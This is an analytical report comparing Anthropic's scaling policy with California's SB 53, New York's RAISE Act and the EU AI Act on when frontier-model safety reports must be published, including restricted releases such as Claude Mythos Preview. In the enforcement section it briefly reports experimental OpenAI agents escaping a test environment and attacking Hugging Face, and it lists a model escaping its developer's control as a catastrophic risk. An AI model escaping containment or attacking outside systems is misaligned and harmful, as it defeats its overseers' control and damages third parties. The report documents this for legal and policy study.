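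In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed and less careful testing. The reason is plausible, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. Version 3.4 of its framework has no such fixed interval. Instead, Anthropic must present test results for each model that a Risk Report covers.

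The February 2026 rewrite was far larger. Under its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had committed to deploy a model only if its capabilities were well short of the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment with public goals, Risk Reports and recommendations for the whole industry. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. A spokesperson replied that the company had said "from the beginning" that it would need to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy".

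Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated rewriting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argued that the earlier strategy of making specific commitments had been a mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gave the company credit for saying openly that it would not keep its promises. But he thought it had still broken promises that people had relied on, and that this made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's future commitments.

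*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, was more favourable. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep, and it valued the new reports for their transparency. But it warned that the reports still depended largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose about itself, and that other developers might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

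The rewrite improved Anthropic's commitments on publication by adding regular reports that cover some unreleased models, but it weakened the rules on what the company must do when the results are bad. Someone who wants a system card before launch could reasonably judge it differently from someone who wants dangerous models held back.

SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to weaken its safety commitments quietly. A developer can still amend the framework it publishes under the law, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic welcomed this effect in December 2025, and Wu quoted the company as saying that the law ensures transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic's rewrite two months later was public and concerned its voluntary policy, so it is not an example of what the law forbids, but it does show how much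 a company can change in a document the law does not clearly cover.

Anthropic has promised an outside review of its procedures about once a year, protection for staff who report violations, and quarterly updates to the board on those reports. These measures might expose a missed deadline, but none carries a fine.

Anthropic's policy did not require some of the company's strictest decisions. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said the policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments that cover models in internal use,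 which would turn a voluntary commitment in the policy into a legal duty.

### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

The most recent argument about Anthropic's compliance concerns a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would reach this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also reach it if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

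Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would then produce an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

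Version 3.4 also settled a disputed case in the less demanding direction. Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. It means the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The change took effect on 8 July, seven days before the coverage date of the August Risk Report.

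METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of that report along with extensive internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published twelve weeks after the report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR questioned the judgement on which some of Anthropic's duties depend, but did not accuse the company of hiding a breach.

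Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. In the reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors go faster. He promised a further report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

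Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner observed that both statements could be true. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

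The distinction affects what Anthropic has to publish. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, at least one outside organisation must review it and publish its comments. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model has crossed the research threshold. On a literal reading of the policy, a finding about future models might not make any present model highly capable, so Anthropic could have met the threshold without yet triggering the mandatory review. It has invited outside reviewers anyway, and METR's review is public. By early November the company was also considering another policy update to preserve human control over frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

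## California and New York: a duty that begins with the first outside user

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. The duty begins when a developer first makes the model available to an outsider for use, so a release to a single company can trigger it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same rule.

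SB 53 is a much narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the new bill further in response to opposition. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

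### Who has to publish

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

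The size test depends on revenue, not on spending or investment. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and spent it on a very large training run would have only the lighter duties while its revenue remained under $500 million. A company whose revenue first passed that amount during 2026 would not become a large developer until January 2027.

A company that only builds products on another developer's model has no duty to publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches this conclusion about New York's law, and California's law defines a frontier developer in the same words.

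### What counts as deploying a model

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The one exception is giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

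A large developer's report must cover how far outside evaluators were involved. Without the exception, the developer would have to publish the report before giving them the model, and could hardly write that part. The Assembly committee's summary of the bill omits the exception, so anyone relying on that summary would wrongly conclude that outside testing triggers the duty.

The test does not depend on general availability, the number of users, the price, or a label such as "preview". If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the computing threshold, Google's first model card for it would have been 22 days late.

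Because the duty applies at the first deployment, the law requires nothing further when the developer later opens the same model to everyone. A developer could learn a good deal about the model's dangers during three months of restricted release and, unless it had substantially modified the model, have no duty under this provision to publish what it learned at general availability.

SB 53 does not define "third party". It defines "affiliate", but uses the term only to add up revenue. A sister company that uses the model in its own products could therefore count as either a third party or part of the developer, and so could contractors who work on the developer's premises.

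### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish on its website:

- its web address
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these is a safety result. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million can therefore comply with a page of product information.

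A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its published safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which it involved outside evaluators
- other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

A developer can put all this in a model card or system card instead of a separate report. But it has to publish the document "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, so it would not be enough to brief the partners confidentially or to send a report only to a regulator, which is the main form of disclosure in the European Union's rules.

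SB 53 requires summaries, sets no minimum length or level of detail, and lets the developer choose the tests. A company could cover three of the four items in one sentence by stating that it had tested a model for help with biological weapons, found the risk acceptable and used one outside evaluator. An independent researcher could not check much from that. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, with test scores and descriptions of method, go far beyond what the law requires.

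The required summaries also cover only catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bias, bad medical advice and most ordinary failures fall outside the definition.

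The wording on cyberattacks matters for restricted releases because developers often restrict models for fear they will be used for hacking. Read literally, the definition covers a model that attacks a power grid by itself but may not cover one that helps a human hacker plan the same attack, because the law counts "expert-level assistance" only for weapons. A developer that limits a model to vetted security teams because it fears misuse by human hackers might therefore have no duty to summarise its tests for that danger.

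A developer may redact the report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It may not redact information because the audience is small or the product is unfinished. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and it must keep the unredacted report for five years.

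### Six invented releases

Suppose a large developer has a new model well above the computing threshold and is considering six ways of giving people access.

| Release | Report due at the start? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff only | No | No third party has access |
| Hired red-teamers, who attack the model to find its weaknesses | No | Their main purpose is evaluation |
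| Fifty partners securing their own software | Yes | They are third parties using the model |
| Partners who use the model and give feedback | Uncertain | "Primary purpose" |
| A free experimental app | Yes | Anyone can use the model |
| A fine-tuned version for vetted scientists | Uncertain if the original already has a report | "Substantially modified" |

If only staff have access, the developer does not have to publish a report, even if thousands of employees use the model every day. A large developer must still send the state private summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. The red-teamers are outsiders, but the exception clearly covers them, however many there are. If one of the firms kept its access after the test and began using the model for its own clients, the exception would no longer apply.

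The fifty partners are there to find and fix flaws in their own products, and anything they learn about the model is incidental. The developer may have good reasons to keep the group small and require secrecy, but those reasons do not affect the duty to publish.

Partners who both use the model and give feedback are the hardest case. The exception refers to the developer's purpose in making the model available, so that purpose probably matters more than what each partner hopes to gain. But "primary" implies that one purpose outweighs the others, and a court would presumably look for evidence of which one does in the contract, the announcement and how the partners used the model.

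A bank that spends four weeks running the developer's test plan and then loses access is mainly evaluating the model, even if it also fixes some of its own bugs. A bank that pays for access, connects the model to its systems and fills in a monthly survey is mainly using it. A lawyer could argue either way about a bank that has free access for three months, works on its own code and reports every failure to the developer, which uses the reports to retrain the model. The developer would have a weaker argument that this was evaluation if it had advertised the programme as a way to protect the banking system.

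The exception is also limited to development of "the frontier model" and does not cover products that contain it. A software company that builds a new app with the model is developing the app, so the model's developer could not rely on the exception merely because the work involves writing code.

The free app is a clear case because the developer is offering the model to the public to use however they want, even if it also collects data on that use and calls the release an experiment.

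The scientists are third parties who want to do research in their own fields, so giving them the model is deployment. If no outsider has had the model before, it is new and a report is due. If the developer has already published a report on the original, the answer depends on whether the fine-tuned version is "substantially modified". SB 53 does not define this phrase, but each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. The state can then penalise the developer for not following its own framework.

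A sensible test would be how much the change affects risk. Fine-tuning the model to design viruses would matter far more than fine-tuning it to format citations, even if both took the same amount of computing. But a developer might give the scientists the original model with its biology filters switched off. If those filters are separate software, the model itself has not changed, and the developer could argue that there is no modified version to report on. That argument fits the wording of the law, even though the scientists would have access to abilities that the public did not.

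### Models below the computing threshold

All six answers assume that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many had used far fewer.

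If those figures match the way the law counts, SB 53 did not require transparency reports for most of the Claude models released in 2026, whether to restricted partners or to the general public, and Anthropic's system cards for those models were voluntary under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. It would then have to publish a framework for its frontier models, but would need transparency reports only for the models above the threshold.

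The figures may not match, however. The legal total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) attributes a similar statement to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish and describes it as the computing power for a single training run. A model whose first run took 6 × 10^25 operations, and whose reinforcement learning took another 5 × 10^25, would be below the threshold on each count but above it in total:

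6 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The total can also grow through updates. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 1 × 10^25 with each new version. The third update brings the total to exactly 10^26, but the law requires a total "greater than" that. The fourth update exceeds it, so that version would be the developer's first frontier model in the series and a report would be due on it, although it might be only slightly better than the previous version.

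Developers often use one model to produce training data for another, and SB 53 does not expressly say whether the computing used to produce that data counts towards the second model's total. A developer that left it out could build a strong model with a low official total.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because a report does not have to state training compute. When a developer releases a model without a report, the public has no easy way to tell whether the developer broke the law or the model is below the threshold.

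Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed capping models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan replied that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored lower on an index of capabilities (137 against 149). The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by counting the computing used for reinforcement learning, but a developer with a more efficient method can still produce a more dangerous model with less computing.

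Legislators wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, considering whether outsiders could verify that a developer or model is covered. The department can only recommend changes, because legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

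### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer that fails to publish a required report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, and it is a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law does not specify whether a report that is thirty days late counts as one violation or thirty.

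SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers. A smaller developer that released a model without the basic report would be breaking the law, but the Attorney General would need another statute to fine it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection is strongest for restricted releases, where few people know a model exists and those who do may have signed confidentiality agreements. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Those protections do not cover contractors or a partner company's staff.

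*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was more hopeful. It presented SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules, with companies disclosing their practices and public bodies checking them. But it too concluded that California needed more capacity to evaluate models.

California did sue a frontier developer in 2026, but under older laws. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, while also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Attorney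 General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists two grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its own framework is closer to these allegations than its duty to publish a model card. A missing model card was not the central complaint, and the duty to publish one would have been of little use against an escape during internal testing, before any deployment. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over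 Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is much less than SB 53's maximum, though the older laws also let the state ask for an injunction and for OpenAI to give up profits. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could replace California's rule with a weaker or stronger one, or block it without a replacement. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and California was still implementing SB 53 when Singer and colleagues published their report in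 November 2026.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom had offered the law as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. Members of Congress introduced their own frontier-model bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation published its criticism partly to argue that Congress should go further than adopting SB 53 as the national standard.

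SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer that supplied a model only to an intelligence agency, under a contract that forbade any public mention of it, could probably rely on the contract exception.

The state's Office of Emergency Services may also let developers report safety incidents under a federal standard instead of California's. That option does not extend to transparency reports, so a developer that had fully briefed the federal government about a restricted release would still have to publish one.

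### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators passed a stricter law and then rewrote it to resemble California's. The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), has the same definition of "deploy", exception for development and evaluation, computing and revenue thresholds, required report contents, and redaction rules. A system card again suffices. Each of the six invented releases therefore has the same result under New York's law as under California's, provided that New York's law applies to the model.

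The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. If all fifty partners worked in Texas and the developer had no operations in New York, the release might fall outside the Act. One partner using the model in Manhattan would seem to bring it under the Act. SB 53 has no such limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the California law may apply to developers outside the state.

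| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Exemption for university research | No | Yes, for accredited institutions in the state |
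| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
| Power to add publication duties by regulation | No | Yes |

Before the rewrite, New York's penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The two states' framework requirements differ slightly in wording, although the law firm describes them as identical. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. Since a developer can publish one framework for both states, New York's wording could raise the standard everywhere.

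New York will also have an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed with the office a statement of its ownership and contacts. Late filing can cost $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. This will help outsiders see which developers are covered, but it won't show which of their models exceed the computing threshold.

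The office's power to make rules may be the most important difference. According to Morrison Foerster, the office can impose additional reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. For example, it might require developers to state how much computing power they used, or to publish test results instead of summaries. In California, either change would require a new law.

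## The European Union: a report to the regulator, a summary for the public

The EU's AI Act does not require a developer to publish a model card or its safety test results at any stage of release. The developer must test and document a frontier model under the supervision of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for general-purpose models. Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code, under which they send the AI Office a detailed report and sometimes publish a summary. Most of these duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, which can mean supplying it to a single customer long before general availability.

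The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". According to guidance from the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest rules but need no transparency report under SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends, so the Commission can know about a model months before the public does.

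### Placing a model on the market

A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge, and even if it calls the release "experimental". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* lists. They include supply through an API (an interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to the model), a cloud service, a download, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app.

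Internal use can count too, if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to check every answer from a chatbot that it sells in Europe, or to screen job applicants in Paris. It is less clear whether a model that wrote most of the chatbot's code is "essential" to it.

The European Commission's earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) went further, explaining that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Use in purely internal processes is exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. On that reading, a frontier model might count as placed on the market as soon as a company's European staff began using it in an in-house coding agent, even if nothing the company sold depended on it.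 This explanation rests on a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines are not binding either. They show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The AI Office had said it would clarify what developers must do while a model is still in development. In *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick found no significant explanation of this in the guidelines.

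### A few partners in Europe, or none

A restricted release to partners in the EU very probably counts as putting the model on the market. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, and a developer that gives one Frankfurt bank access through an API has made the model available there for use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exemption might protect a trial in which the bank runs the developer's test plan on dummy accounts. It would fit poorly if the bank were using the model to search its live payment system for flaws.

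A release that excludes the EU ordinarily does not trigger the EU's obligations. The recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu ties them to placing a model on the market, and Orrick notes that every example in the guidelines refers to the EU market. But if a partner, even one with headquarters in the US, builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the original developer generally remains responsible for the model unless it has clearly excluded such use. Freshfields explains that the partner takes over the duties if the developer has done so.

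If an American partner's engineers use the model in Dublin or Munich, the developer would have trouble arguing that it had kept the model out of Europe, even if the contract lists an American address. A developer that withholds a model from every European customer could still place it on the market by using it internally, if the model is essential to another product it sells in the EU.

### What signatories must give the AI Office

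The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the Code's safety and security rules in a separate chapter.

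| Event | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves its safety framework, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | The full framework, within five business days of approval | A summary, if necessary |
| The model goes on the market | The Model Report, or an interim report with the full one up to 15 business days later | A summary, if necessary; no deadline |
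| The company's case for accepting the risk weakens materially | An updated report, within five business days of its approval | An updated summary, if necessary |
| Six months pass (most capable models only) | An updated report, with some exceptions | An updated summary, if necessary |

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation of people. The definition of the cyber risk expressly includes making attacks easier for malicious people, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may not cover.

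Outside evaluators must normally take part in the assessment, and Samwald and colleagues suggest that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. A developer therefore cannot easily leave the assessment until the last week before launch.

The results go into the Model Report, which the AI Office must be able to read by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7). In the report, the signatory must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe how it has used the model so far, including to develop other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Only national security law can justify redactions.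 The report contains far more information than the summaries California requires, but the AI Office must keep it confidential.

A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risks, but the test results can follow later. The assessment itself must be complete before the model goes on the market.

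Google took about fifteen business days to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even under the Code, a regulator might have to wait that long for the details of a model the public was already using, but it would have the company's reasons for accepting the risk almost from the start.

The duty to update the report matters for releases that begin small. Suppose a developer justifies the risk of a model that can hack partly by noting that only fifty vetted companies can use it. If the developer then opens the model to everyone, that justification no longer holds and the developer must assess the risk again. Under California's law, by contrast, the developer could open the same model to the public without a new report.

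The deadline for the update depends on what changes. If the developer deliberately changes the model itself, for instance by training it further, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. If only the model's use changes, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware that an update is needed. A developer could argue that the looser rule covers wider access to an unchanged model, although it would have planned that access and so known about it in advance.

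### When the public gets a summary

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary has to include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

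The measure sets no deadline and does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. In practice the developer decides first, and the AI Office can challenge the decision. A developer that restricts a release could argue that it has briefed its partners and the AI Office, and that a public summary would not help people who cannot use the model.

That argument leaves out people who face the risk without having access. A hospital outside the partner group might want to know how quickly a new model can break into systems like its own. Independent researchers reading a summary might notice that the developer had used a weak test. A summary could help assess and mitigate the risk, so the small audience alone should not decide whether one is published. But a developer that disagreed could still argue under the Code that a summary was unnecessary, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer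 to publish once an outsider can use a covered model.

A signatory also does not have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, the new model needs a reference model that the developer knows well and has no reason to think unacceptably dangerous. The reference must either have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer then has to satisfy three conditions:

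- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It knows of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

Suppose a company's existing model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, and a cheaper new model with the same safeguards solves 55 per cent. The new model could qualify on cyber risk. It would not qualify if it solved 75 per cent, or if it lacked the old model's filters. Each risk is compared separately, so a model that was weaker at hacking but better at biology would presumably still need a summary where one was necessary.

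OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it said GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because the company's reasoning models were stronger. But the Code requires the developer to run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

The exemption is of little use for a restricted release of a company's most capable model yet, since such a model will usually outperform its predecessors on the relevant tests. It could matter more for a specialised version of an older model. The experts' definition treats a model with different safeguards as a different version, so removing the biology filters for a group of scientists would count as a relevant change. SB 53 leaves that case unclear.

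### Who signed, and what binds the rest

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories to the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign.

Meta still has to comply with the Act. A company outside the Code must show that it meets its legal obligations by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission assesses its arguments. Such a company has no commitment under Measure 10.2 to publish a summary, and it cannot claim the 15-day delay. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

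The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models placed on the market before then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a small group of mostly American organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic published a full system card, so officials in Brussels could read about the model, but they could not run it. A European bank could not learn from the card which of its own systems were vulnerable.

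It was unclear whether the Act applied. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS had little doubt that Mythos was a model with systemic risk, but questioned whether the EU had any authority over it at that point. The Act covers some AI systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it. CMS could not say whether this would include a model that was blocked in Europe but used to hack software there. It thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market.

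The testing argument looks weak, because the partners were using Mythos to find and repair flaws in real software. Anthropic would have a better argument if it had not supplied the model in the EU, but that would depend on where the partners' engineers worked. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, an Anthropic employee told the European Parliament that Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by July. If one of them was using the model in the EU, Anthropic had probably placed it on the market and, as a signatory, owed the AI Office a Model Report.

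The Commission implied that Anthropic had duties but did not specify them. On 7 May its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the company had to be transparent, give the Commission assurances and reduce the risks from its services. Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) quotes him as insisting that the issue was not access, since the EU had laws for dealing with such risks. The Commission had held four or five meetings with the company.

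Many in Brussels nevertheless wanted access. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission had been trying to get it for weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the AI Office, European businesses and governments. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, warned that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, was more sympathetic, suggesting that Anthropic may have wanted the best testers and the smallest risk of leaks. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", while Britain's AI Security Institute had a record of testing models.

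Anthropic was also arguably doing what the EU's rules encouraged. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* pointed out that staged access for vetted users is among the recommended ways of reducing systemic risk. But restricting who can use a model does not reassure a regulator that cannot check how dangerous the model is.

At the end of May, Anthropic offered to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body with access. The two sides then negotiated for months over what ENISA could do with the model, and temporary American restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives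 EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the agency did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after most of the Mythos dispute had passed. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

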